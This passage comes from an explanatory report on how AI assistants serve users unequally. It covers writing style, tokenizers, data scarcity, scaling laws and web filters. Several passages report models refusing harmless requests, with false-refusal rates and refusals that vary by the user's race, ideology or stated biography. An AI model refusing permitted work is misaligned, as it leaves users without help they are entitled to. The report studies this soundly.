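The largest recent test of writing style concerns people who learned English as a second language. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started with requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, such as to draft or edit a text. They used a language model to translate each request into English several times, at different levels of English skill. They then sent 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models and had another language model rate the responses from 1 to 5.

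They varied five qualities on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), using a rubric that teachers developed for marking the essays of English learners:

- Content is how relevant and well developed the ideas are.
- Organisation is the order and coherence of the text.
- Vocabulary covers the range and choice of words.
- Language use is mainly grammar.
- Mechanics covers spelling, punctuation and capitals.

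A one-level rise in one of these qualities was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the response's rating. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase of only about 0.21 points. If the relationship is linear, going from very poor to excellent in the most influential quality corresponds to an increase of 0.42 points, about the same as for a model a hundred times larger.

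Content and mechanics mattered most. The effect of content is hard to call unfair, because the rubric defines very poor content as vague, off-topic or lacking in detail, and a human editor would also struggle with a vague request. Mechanics is a better test of unfairness, because a misspelled request usually contains the same information as a correctly spelled one.

Zhou and colleagues also examined how the responses were written. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but requests with poor organisation or a narrow vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weaknesses. This is a problem for people who ask for a cover letter because they can't write a good one themselves. The researchers conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the gap than organisation and vocabulary do. Their figures support this for the style of the responses but not for their overall quality,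 where mechanics was one of the two strongest influences.

A further analysis compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still helped, organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar went with slightly worse responses. Results also varied by task. In fiction writing, for example, a richer vocabulary in the request went with a lower rating. Fluent users therefore get better answers on average, but that average is a poor guide to how any one mistake affects the response.

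The test may not have measured the size of these effects accurately. Machine translations from Chinese may not resemble what Chinese speakers write, let alone what speakers of Haitian Creole write. The judge's ratings correlated moderately (0.55) with those of human readers. The test also covered only the first response, and a user can often get a better one by asking again. Zhou and colleagues answer that the extra turns are themselves a burden.

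Style can matter even when the English is correct. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, a 2025 study of ten models, rewrote test questions in the styles of different imagined people, or personas, while requiring standard American grammar and common words. Adding different attributes to the same persona changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three tests. By chance, a persona would do this about 2% of the time on a single test and almost never on all three. But every model received the same rewritten questions, so a rewrite that muddled a question would have hurt them all. Performance patterns correlated with the persona's education and native language. Telling whether the models handled the style poorly or the rewriting lost some of the meaning would require checking the rewritten questions.

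### Why names, biographies and writing style give different results

These tests change different things, and a model can pass one and fail another.

| What changes | How the answer could get worse | What the test cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| The user's name | The model guesses a gender or ethnicity and tailors the answer to a stereotype | Whether stronger clues about the user would have more effect |
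| A stated biography | The model withholds an answer, imitates the user or gets distracted | Whether real users reveal this much |
| The writing style | The model misreads the request, lacks details or copies the style | Whether the model treats the person differently or just understands the text less well |

A well-trained model can easily ignore a person's name, which is weak evidence about them and has no bearing on most requests. A biography is harder to ignore because people usually give an assistant background information so that it will use it, and the model has to work out which parts are relevant. A good tutor would explain photosynthesis differently to someone who left school at twelve but would still choose the same answer on a multiple-choice test, so the drop in Claude's accuracy is clear evidence of a fault.

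Writing style can affect whether a system understands a request. Rufus's trouble with zero copula can be explained by its failure to learn a common way of asking a question, without any stereotype about the customer. Misunderstanding and stereotyping leave the customer with the same result, but a developer needs to know which one caused it. Teaching Rufus more grammar would help it answer the question about the jacket, but would not help a model that understands a question and declines to answer it.

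An investigator can separate these causes by asking Marie's tax question in standard English and in her own English, each with and without her biography. A fifth version should include a biography of the same length that has no information about education or nationality. If accuracy falls with that one too, as Llama 3's results suggest it might, the extra text is part of the cause. The questions should have definite answers, so the investigator can tell helpful tailoring from a loss of accuracy.

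### What is known about newer models

No known study exactly repeats the biography study on models from 2025 or 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all replaced the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested. It would be a mistake to apply the 69.3% figure to a current version of Claude or to assume that the problem has gone away.

The closest evidence on current models comes from *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which gave models political topics along with user biographies. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. The biographies may not have caused these refusals, since a model may decline to discuss Gaza or abortion with anyone. For two Llama models, the refusal rate varied by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's race or ideology, but by only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. Education may therefore matter less on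 political topics than it did for Claude 3 Opus on science questions.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, and found that they had become rarer in most newer model families but more common in newer versions of Gemma. The choice of model had the largest effect on false refusals, followed by the task and then the persona. This fits the results from 2024, when GPT-4 answered nearly every science question correctly whoever seemed to be asking, while Claude 3 Opus did not.

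Repeating the experiment would take little work. Asking each of the 1,817 questions four times with each of the four biographies, and four times with no biography, takes 36,340 short prompts, and a program can mark the answers. Testing with people's own writing would take more work, because someone has to recruit them and find out what they meant to ask.

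## How much of a gap comes from missing training data

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have far fewer, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. An earlier World Bank report estimated that 19% of people speak English, while English makes up 45% of web addresses, 56% of the open datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face and nearly 98% of scientific papers.

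A shortage of training text is therefore an obvious possible cause when an assistant helps Dana better than Marie. How much of the gap it explains depends on how quickly a model improves with more data from a group, and on how well data from other groups can replace the missing data. Researchers have studied both by training hundreds of models on different amounts and mixtures of data. Their results suggest that a shortage matters a great deal for languages with very little text, but hardly at all for some other groups.

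### How much text each language has

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. In September 2025, Danish made up 0.44% of the archive's latest crawl and Panjabi 0.0074%, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025), though Danish has about six million speakers and Panjabi more than a hundred million. Such counts are rough for small languages. Common Crawl's detection software can identify 160 languages, which don't include Cornish or Sardinian.

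Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ. In April 2026, OBDILCI, a research group that studies languages online, ran a new detection program on the million most visited websites and found that English made up 22% of their pages (*1st MECILDI runs 4/2026*, 2026). The group rejects the usual figure of 50%, arguing that older methods fail to account for multilingual sites. About a third of these websites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each, according to OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*. Counting such a site as English misses its other versions. For training, though, the amount of text matters more than the number of versions, and a hotel's booking page in seven languages gives a model little to learn from.

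Collections of training text contain far more text in some languages than in others. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used MADLAD-400, a filtered collection based on Common Crawl that covers more than 400 languages. The table shows how much distinct text MADLAD-400 has in six of these languages.

| Language | Tokens | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 100% |
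| Russian | 705 billion | 25% |
| French | 363 billion | 13% |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 4.5% |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.28% |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.03% |

If English has 1.5 billion speakers and Hindi 600 million, the collection holds about 1,900 tokens for each English speaker and 13 for each Hindi speaker. The published figures don't include a total for Haitian Creole, but one of the team's training mixtures allows an estimate. It weighted languages with little text roughly in proportion to how much they had, and Creole's weight was 18% of Swahili's. That suggests about 140 million tokens of Creole, or one for every 20,000 tokens of English.

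Some of this text doesn't exist because poverty keeps people offline, whatever language they speak. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in poorer countries five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of the average person's total budget. In 2023, fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries used basic digital services such as email and web search.

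### How error falls as a group's data grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a model's error on one group depends on its training data. They were studying simpler models than chat assistants, mostly classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as benign and malignant skin lesions. For a group g:

error = σ² *n*_g^(−*p*) + τ² *n*^(−*q*) + δ

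Here *n*_g is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the number from all groups together.

- σ² *n*_g^(−*p*) is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. A larger σ² makes it bigger, and a larger *p* makes it shrink faster.
- τ² *n*^(−*q*) is the pooled term, the part that examples from any group can reduce.
- δ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects.

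Rolf and colleagues give a simple case in which both shrinking terms appear. To make a prediction, a model multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds the results to a constant that differs by group. Everyone's data helps to estimate the weights, but estimating a group's constant requires data from that group. Something similar may apply to Marie's question. American tax rules are the same in any language, so a model can learn them from English text, but it needs Creole text to learn how Creole speakers talk about them.

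As a worked example, let σ² = 10, *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, with no pooled term. Of a million training examples, 990,000 come from group A and 10,000 from group B:

error for A = 10 ÷ √990,000 + 0.05 ≈ 0.06

error for B = 10 ÷ √10,000 + 0.05 = 0.15

The model gets 6% of A's cases wrong and 15% of B's. B's error is 10 percentage points above δ, and halving that excess takes four times the data, because the excess shrinks with the square root of *n*_g. Increasing B's data to 40,000 examples would therefore cut its error by 5 percentage points, to 10%. Adding the same 30,000 examples to A would cut A's error by only about 0.015 points. This is why the lowest average error often requires giving small groups more than their share of the data. A test with the same 99-to-1 mix of users would report an overall error of 6.1%, which would not reveal B's higher error.

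The formula also defines how much of a gap comes from missing data, which is the part that would disappear if the worse-served group had as much data as the better-served one. In the example, that is the whole 9-point gap, because both groups have the same δ. If B's cases were harder to judge, so that its δ was 0.08, B's error would rise to 18% and the gap to 12 points. Giving B 990,000 examples would remove 9 of those points, so missing data would explain three-quarters of the gap.

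#### What the formula looks like on real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five real datasets and let *p* and *q* differ between groups. The table shows the fitted *p* for some groups. The last column shows how many times more data from the group would halve the part of the error that depends on that data.

| What the model predicts | Group | *p* | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the thing in a picture moves by air or land | Animals | 0.47 | 4.4 times |
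| The same | Vehicles | 0.54 | 3.6 times |
| Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over | 0.20 | 32 times |
| The same | Patients under 55 | 0.13 | About 200 times |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Men | 0.21 | 27 times |
| The same | Women | 0.018 | Out of reach |

The *p* of 0.5 in the worked example is optimistic. It is close to the exponents found for pictures of animals and vehicles, but the exponents for most groups of people were much lower, so extra data from the group would help far more slowly.

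For women in the income data, the fit can't distinguish error that shrinks very slowly from error that doesn't shrink at all. The estimate of δ, the part that doesn't shrink, is practically zero, but its uncertainty range is wide enough to include most of the error that the fit attributes to women's own data. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking any of these values literally, because quite different combinations of them can fit the same results.

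They also varied each group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. In the picture test, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the examples. Between those extremes, overall error barely changed, although the error for each group could change considerably. A developer that tracks only overall error could therefore change its data mixture and make one group's results much worse without noticing.

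### Text from other languages and repeated text

Researchers usually measure the pretraining of a language model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, to find out how loss depends on the languages in the training text. Their law, also called ATLAS, starts from a standard formula:

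loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and *E* is the unpredictability that remains in any text. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the results.

For models trained on only one language, we can use the fitted constants to calculate how much a shortage of text raises the loss. After one pass through all 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, the data term *B* ÷ *D*^β adds about 0.42 to the loss. After one pass through 2.8 trillion tokens of English, it adds about 0.03. If Hindi had as much text as English, its data term would be about 0.04, so nearly all of the difference in this term comes from the amount of text rather than from anything peculiar to Hindi.

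Real assistants do better than this in Hindi because they also learn from other languages. The team accounts for this by replacing *D* with effective data, which is the sum of three amounts:

- text in the language itself
- text in a few languages that often appear alongside it in training, each with its own weight
- text in all the remaining languages, with one shared weight

Suppose a model is trained on 1 billion tokens of a Creole language and 99 billion tokens of English, and each token in one language helps the model with the other language a tenth as much as a token in that language would. The Creole then has 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9 billion effective tokens, more than nine-tenths of which come from English. English has 99 + 0.1 × 1 = 99.1 billion. The ratio of English to Creole is 99 to 1 in the training text but only about 9 to 1 in effective data, so transfer between languages can make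 up for much of a shortage, but not all of it.

A developer can also show the model the same text more than once. If a language has *U* tokens of distinct text and the model reads *D* tokens in total, with *D* larger than *U*, the repeated text counts as:

*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) ÷ λ]

The repetition parameter λ controls how quickly repeated text loses value. The table uses 1 billion tokens and λ = 0.5.

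| Passes through the text | Effective tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 billion |
| 2 | 1.79 billion |
| 4 | 2.55 billion |
| 10 | 2.98 billion |
| No limit | 3.00 billion |

Four passes over the same text are worth about two and a half passes' worth of new text, and no number of passes is worth more than three. If the same λ applied to Haitian Creole, its 140 million tokens would count for at most about 420 million. In the experiments, training on Hindi and Swahili alone gave diminishing returns because the text was repeated. A run of 42 billion tokens would go through all the Swahili text about 55 times.

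Good evidence supports including text in other languages in the formula. On language mixtures the team held out from fitting, the full law accounted for 82% of the variation in loss. A version that counted only the language's own text accounted for 64%, and its predictions for the largest models were worse than guessing the average.

### Which languages help each other

To test whether training on one language helps a model learn another, Longpre and colleagues trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained a second model on an equal mixture of the two languages and recorded how many tokens it took to reach the same loss. If it took 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the other language neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if it took 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it took 105 billion.

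The team tested fewer than a hundred pairs this way and estimated the remaining pairs in a table of 38 languages from experiments that needed less compute. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main results, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Closely related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative results with every partner.

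Sharing a script seemed to matter more than belonging to the same language family. Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both averages are negative, so even languages that share a script tended to interfere with each other, at least in these models of 2 billion parameters. Scores were better in larger models. When one language helped another, the reverse wasn't reliably true unless the two shared both a script and a family.

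The negative averages are consistent with the idea that other languages make up for missing text. These experiments compare text in another language with more training on the target language, and a scarce language soon runs out of new text. In the example with λ = 0.5, an eleventh pass through a billion tokens adds the equivalent of about 9 million new ones, while a billion tokens of other languages at a weight of 0.1 add the equivalent of 100 million.

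An earlier scaling law assumed that languages help each other only within a family. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ShapleyLaw* by training two models on text that was half Chinese. For one model, the rest was nearly all Spanish, with 0.5% Japanese. For the other, the Spanish and Japanese proportions were reversed. The three languages belong to different families, but the model trained on more Japanese had a much lower loss on Chinese. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the many words that Chinese and Japanese share.

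They then calculated how much each language helps every other using Shapley values, which average the improvement a language brings when it joins each possible combination of languages. The pattern was almost identical in models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, with a correlation of 0.989 even after leaving out each language's effect on itself. A developer could therefore use a small, cheap model to find out which languages are likely to help, although both models are tiny by current standards.

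Longpre and colleagues' transfer experiments do not include Haitian Creole. The language uses the Latin alphabet and takes most of its vocabulary from French, so training on French text probably helps a model with Creole.

### What it costs to add languages

A model has a limited number of parameters in which to store what it learns, so adding languages can make it worse at those it already handles. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it by training models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal amounts of each, and fitted this formula:

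loss = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ ÷ *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ ÷ *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages, *D* is now the number of tokens in each language, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The fitted φ is 0.11, so a model needs more parameters to cover more languages. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as languages are added, because training on the others helps.

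If a developer goes from 10 languages to 40 without changing the model's size or the amount of text per language, the part of the loss due to limited size grows by about 16% (a factor of 4^0.11), and the part due to limited text shrinks by about 5%. Whether the model gets worse overall depends on how large each part was to begin with. In the experiments, the penalty was smaller for larger models.

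To quadruple the number of languages without any loss of performance, a developer needs a model about 1.4 times as large, 2.74 times as much text in total, and about 3.8 times as much computation. Each language then needs 32% less text than before. The calculation assumes that every language can supply an equal share of the text, and it doesn't account for repeating text during training. A developer therefore can't apply it directly to Swahili if the plan requires 20 billion tokens and only 770 million exist.

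English gains less from other languages than they gain from English, and multilingual training hurt English the most in these experiments. A developer that judges its models mainly in English therefore has a reason to keep the share of other languages in the training data small. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of the training tokens for Meta's Llama 3 were in languages other than English.

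### Groups whose share of the data hardly matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that a badly served group often does not need more data, although the results for languages might suggest otherwise. They took models already trained for a task, such as detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays or recognising toxic comments, and trained each one further on eleven datasets of the same size. Across the datasets, the share of one group rose in steps from 0% to 100%.

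For some groups, accuracy stayed the same whatever their share of the data used in this further training. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether that data included none of them or only them. By contrast, a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. The slopes, which measure the change in accuracy as a group's share of the data rises from 0 to 100%, ranged from 0 to 0.14.

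How differently the model represented the groups internally predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. The usual explanations, that a group was rare in the original training data or that the original model served it badly, didn't predict this, and such groups often gained nothing. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it gives an answer. If the lists for older and younger patients with the same diagnosis look alike, what the model learns from one group works for the other, so it matters little which group the examples come from.

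Alloula and colleagues proved a version of this. Let ε be an upper limit on the distance between two groups' internal representations, comparing cases with the same correct answer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If two models share these representations and differ only in the mixture of groups used to train the final step, then for either group:

difference in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

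With ε = 0.01 and overall accuracies half a point apart, changing the mixture can't move either group's accuracy by more than 2.5 points. The limit is less informative for groups that look very different to the model. With ε = 0.3, it allows a change of more than 60 points, though the actual change may be smaller.

In one test, a model had to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Its accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many red ones it had trained on, because colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. But its accuracy on digits under 5 fell steeply when it had trained on few of them, because learning that a 7 is odd doesn't help the model recognise a 3.

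These findings apply less clearly to language models. Most experiments changed only the last layer of the network, which limits the effect any mixture of data can have. When Alloula and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch, they found the same pattern, but the effects were up to ten times as steep. Every task also had only two possible answers. They leave the balance of languages in general-purpose models to future research, and warn that people could misuse their results to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

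Their explanation still suggests which gaps more text would close. A question in Creole shares few tokens with the same question in English, so a model trained on little Creole text will probably represent the two very differently, and more Creole text should help. Questions that omit the verb "to be" differ less from standard English, so a moderate number of examples might be enough. A lack of text by or about Iranians probably doesn't explain Claude 3 Opus's refusals in the biography tests, since the model answered many of the same questions for other people.

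### When more data does not help

Some errors remain because the request leaves out facts the assistant needs. If Marie asks how to file without mentioning her child, the assistant can learn about the child only by asking, however much text it was trained on. Errors of this kind belong to δ, and they may be more common for people who don't know which facts an American tax adviser needs. Collecting more Creole text would not reduce that part of the gap, but teaching the assistant to ask a follow-up question could.

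More data couldn't fix the wrong labels in the hiring tool described earlier, and wrong labels can also go unnoticed. Suppose the raters who prepare Creole examples mistakenly believe that unmarried parents must file as single, and mark answers accordingly. If the same raters also write the test, the model's measured error will fall as the data grows, and the developer will think the problem is nearly solved.

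A group's training data can also lack the subjects its members need. A collection of Creole news and sermons might contain 100 million tokens but no explanation of an American tax form. The formulas account for the amount of text a group has, but not its subject. Because nearly all scientific papers are in English, a model may have to learn most technical subjects in English and then explain them in a language whose training text rarely covers them.

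More training data can even make a model worse. The skin-lesion collection that Rolf and colleagues used combines several studies. One of them, SONIC, contains only benign lesions and supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. When the team removed SONIC from the training data, the model's score for telling benign from malignant lesions in the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. The scaling formula can't describe this result, because in it error always falls as the total grows. A developer that buys a large, cheap collection of text from one unusual source runs a similar risk.

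### From loss to useful answers

Neither set of formulas predicts how helpful a finished assistant will be. Rolf and colleagues predict errors on narrow tasks, and Longpre and colleagues predict loss during pretraining, before anyone tunes the model to answer questions. The models in *ATLAS* also had at most 8 billion parameters.

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it can hide the failures that matter to a user. If only one Creole page in 100,000 is about tax, a model could learn nothing about tax in Creole and its average loss would barely change. The team also drew one of its test sets from the same web collection as the training text. A low loss on that set shows that the model is good at predicting the kind of text people have put online, which may be quite unlike the questions they would ask an assistant.

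The effect of a small difference in prediction depends on the task. Suppose two models must each choose 50 tokens in a row correctly to complete a calculation. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time completes about 61% of calculations, while one that gets each right 97% of the time completes about 22%. Real errors are not independent, and models can correct some of their mistakes, but the example shows how a modest gap in loss might become a large gap in long tasks. On an easy question, the same two models might give equally good answers.

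The earlier results for Swahili and Japanese show that the amount of text is only a rough guide to how well a finished assistant works, and Maltese shows this even more clearly. It made up 0.0036% of Common Crawl's September 2025 crawl, half the share of Panjabi. Yet GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English in the European dialogue games, while Mistral Large 3 did far worse. Both companies could download the same Maltese pages, including the many laws and official documents that the European Union publishes in the language. The amount of Maltese on the web therefore can't explain the gap between the two models. Part of it must come from what each company did with the text, what else it collected, and how large a model it trained.

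## How tokenizers, data filters and later training widen a gap

After collecting web pages, a developer discards some of them, splits the rest into tokens and tunes the model on people's ratings of its answers. Any of these steps can make the model serve one group worse than another, even if the developer collected the same amount of text for both.

### How a tokenizer decides what to keep whole

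Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding or a similar method. The procedure starts from single characters or bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose, such as 32,000 tokens.

Suppose the sample contains the English word "tax" 1,000 times and the Haitian Creole word for it, "taks", 5 times. The letters "t" and "a" occur together 1,005 times, more than any other pair, so the first merge creates "ta". The next merge creates "tax", which occurs 1,000 times. If the vocabulary has room for only these two additions, "tax" is one token and "taks" is three ("ta", "k" and "s").

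Text in non-Latin scripts can take more tokens. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores an unaccented Latin letter as one byte and a Kannada or Burmese letter as three. When the vocabulary has no entry for a character, many tokenizers split it into bytes, so a single letter can take three tokens.

*Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) measured the effect on 1,997 sentences translated into every language in the test, using the tokenizers of three models from 2023 and 2024. LLaMA and Mistral each have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5 has one of about 150,000.

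| Tokens per sentence | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| German | 42.6 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| Russian | 50.5 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Vietnamese | 87.0 | 83.8 | 38.1 |
| Arabic | 106.2 | 104.4 | 44.2 |

A bigger vocabulary helps the languages for which the developer adds entries. Qwen's larger vocabulary cut the token count by 38% to 58% in Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but by only 3% to 11% in the other ten languages. Four Indian languages gained almost nothing, and Qwen's tokenizer still covered only 0.7 to 1.1 characters per token in them, compared with 4.7 in English.

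In 2023, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues showed in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues studied 22 languages on OpenAI's paid service in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results. These speakers also tended to live where the service was already less affordable.

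Newer tokenizers still differ from one another, though mostly on languages from outside Europe. Hakimov and colleagues counted tokens per word for their nine models and found almost the same pattern at every company. English, German and the larger Romance languages took 1.4 to 1.9 tokens per word, while Finnish, Maltese, Greek and several others took 2.6 to 3.1. *M-GATE* found large differences between companies for Khmer and Tigrinya. Google's tokenizer used 2.2 times as many tokens per character for Khmer as for English, and 3.4 times as many for Tigrinya. Mistral's and Nvidia's used 10 to 13 times as many for these languages as for English. At equal prices per token, the same Khmer text could cost about six times as much from one company as from another.

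#### Characters, words and sentences give different answers

The measured gap between languages depends heavily on the unit of comparison. *M-GATE* finds that Chinese, Japanese and Korean need 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English, but it warns that a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025) compared whole sentences instead. Sentences in simplified Chinese characters averaged 56.8 tokens, only 13% more than the 50.2 for Latin script. Sentences in Burmese script averaged 357.2, about seven times as many as in Latin script.

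Comparing languages by word count is no more reliable than comparing them by character count. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) calculated that the context window of TinyLlama, the amount of text this small model can take in at once, holds 1,528 words in Latin script and 91 in Kannada, a ratio of almost 17 to 1. But one Kannada word often carries the meaning of several English words, so the word counts overstate the gap. The same paper gives about 75 tokens for a sentence in Latin script and 713 for one in Kannada, a ratio of 9.5. That is still a severe handicap, and a Kannada speaker could not learn of it from the model's published description. For a fair comparison, an investigator should count tokens in translations of the same sentences.

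### What the extra tokens cost

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, models write one token at a time, and a context window holds a fixed number of tokens. Text that needs more tokens therefore usually costs more, takes longer to write and fills more of the window. The calculation below uses an average sentence from the table above to work out these effects. It assumes an answer of twenty such sentences, a price of $25 per million tokens written, a speed of 50 tokens a second and a window of 8,192 tokens.

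| | LLaMA, English | LLaMA, Arabic | Qwen2.5, English | Qwen2.5, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in one sentence | 30.5 | 106.2 | 26.6 | 44.2 |
| Price of the answer | 1.5 cents | 5.3 cents | 1.3 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Time to write it | 12 seconds | 42 seconds | 11 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Sentences that fit in the window | 268 | 77 | 307 | 185 |

With LLaMA's tokenizer, a hundred-sentence tenancy agreement in Arabic is too long for the context window, so the assistant has to work without part of it. An English speaker can paste in the same agreement in English and still have room for a long conversation about it.

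Someone who pays a flat monthly fee doesn't pay more, but she may reach her usage limit sooner. A business that runs the assistant pays the extra cost and may respond by setting a lower length limit for answers in Arabic or by using a cheaper model. The relative difference is smaller if the model reasons in English before it answers, whatever language the user writes in, because the extra tokens then affect only the question and the final answer.

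Hakimov and colleagues measured what their dialogue games cost to run. Across all nine models, the median language other than English cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as in English and achieved 58% of its English score. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 50% more tokens per word than the median model, so a buyer who compared only list prices would underestimate its relative cost. But Gemma 4 gave better value in twelve of the other languages, including Spanish and Portuguese, than in English.

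The 31% is well below the doubling one would expect from tokens per word in Finnish or Estonian. It is a median over 29 languages, many well covered, and languages with long words need fewer words to say the same thing. Measured bills are therefore a better guide than tokens per word where both exist.

#### Memory, energy and training

While a model writes, it keeps a record of the text so far, and each token in that record takes up memory. *Efficiency Measured in English* calculates that 32 simultaneous TinyLlama users, each with one sentence, need 52 megabytes in Latin script and 490 in Kannada. The design of the model can matter more than the tokenizer. To hold the same sentence, LLaMA 7B needs from 9.5 times as much memory as Qwen2.5 7B in German to 22 times as much in Arabic. LLaMA's way of storing each token takes about nine times as much memory, and the rest of the difference comes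 from the number of tokens.

Energy use can rise faster than the number of tokens. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Qwen 3 32B wrote about ten times as many tokens when solving problems as in ordinary conversation, and used 23 times as much energy per response. Long responses fill the memory, so the hardware can work on fewer at once (128 instead of 512), and each token then takes more energy. Although the comparison is between tasks rather than languages, it suggests that a Burmese answer with seven times as many tokens could use more than seven times the energy on a busy server, while on a server with memory to spare the increase would be closer to proportional.

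Training a model of a given size on twice as many tokens costs roughly twice as much, because most of the computation is the same for each token. Only the computation that compares each token with earlier ones grows with the square of a text's length. *The Token Tax* (2025) assumes that the whole cost grows with the square of the token count. It estimates that training the largest Llama 3.1 model cost $105 million in English and would cost $420 million in a language that needs twice as many tokens per word. That fourfold increase would follow if the developer also doubled the size of the model.

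### Does cutting words into pieces make answers worse?

There are good reasons to expect tokenizers to widen the gap between languages. A model that receives a word as "ta", "k" and "s" has to learn what the pieces mean together. If the developer measures training text in tokens, two languages with equal totals may also have very unequal data coverage. With LLaMA's tokenizer, a billion tokens hold about 33 million English sentences but only 9.4 million Arabic ones.

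*The Token Tax* found that accuracy on translated exam questions tended to fall as the number of tokens per word rose, in ten models and five subjects, but it cautions in the caption to its results that this is a correlation. Languages with little text get few entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and models would answer worse in those languages even if they had more entries. *M-GATE* found a correlation of 0.86 between a language's translation scores and the logarithm of its share of the web, so the amount of text predicts translation quality well without any information about tokenizers.

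Statistical models can't easily separate the effect of how much text a language has from the effect of tokenization. In *DEPART* (2026), a language's accuracy typically differed from the average by about 8 percentage points on language understanding and 9 on reasoning. Features such as script and language family, which can be looked up without running a model, explained 79% and 92% of the variation, leaving unexplained deviations of 3.5 and 2.1 points. But script is correlated with both the amount of text and how finely a tokenizer splits that text, so the result doesn't show which one to fix.

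Results in Finnish give some evidence that a strong model can cope with words split into small pieces. Finnish takes about twice as many tokens per word as English, yet GPT-5.4 scored 93.6 in Finnish and 91.8 in English in the dialogue games. The model did equally well in Estonian and Latvian, but less well in Hungarian and Lithuanian, which have similar token counts. Hakimov and colleagues call a high token count a symptom of scarce data rather than a cause of poor performance. That seems right for the largest commercial models, but is less certain for small models and for scripts where a token covers less than one letter. The extra tokens still add cost and delay, whether or not they reduce performance.

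### Whose writing the filters remove

Much of the web is spam, menus, error messages and pornography, so developers discard most of what they collect. They usually run a program that identifies the language of each page, then apply simple rules, such as removing pages that contain banned words. Many also use a classifier to score each page for quality or toxicity, and drop pages that score too low on quality or too high on toxicity.

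In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues studied C4, a widely used collection of English web pages whose makers had deleted every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words. The researchers rebuilt the deleted portion and estimated the dialect of each page. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

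The list was also poor at detecting pornography. Only about 31% of a sample of deleted pages were in groups of mainly sexual material, while others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people were among the most likely to be deleted. The researchers read fifty such pages for each word and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of these deletions were what the makers of C4 intended, but a substantial minority removed ordinary writing about people's lives.

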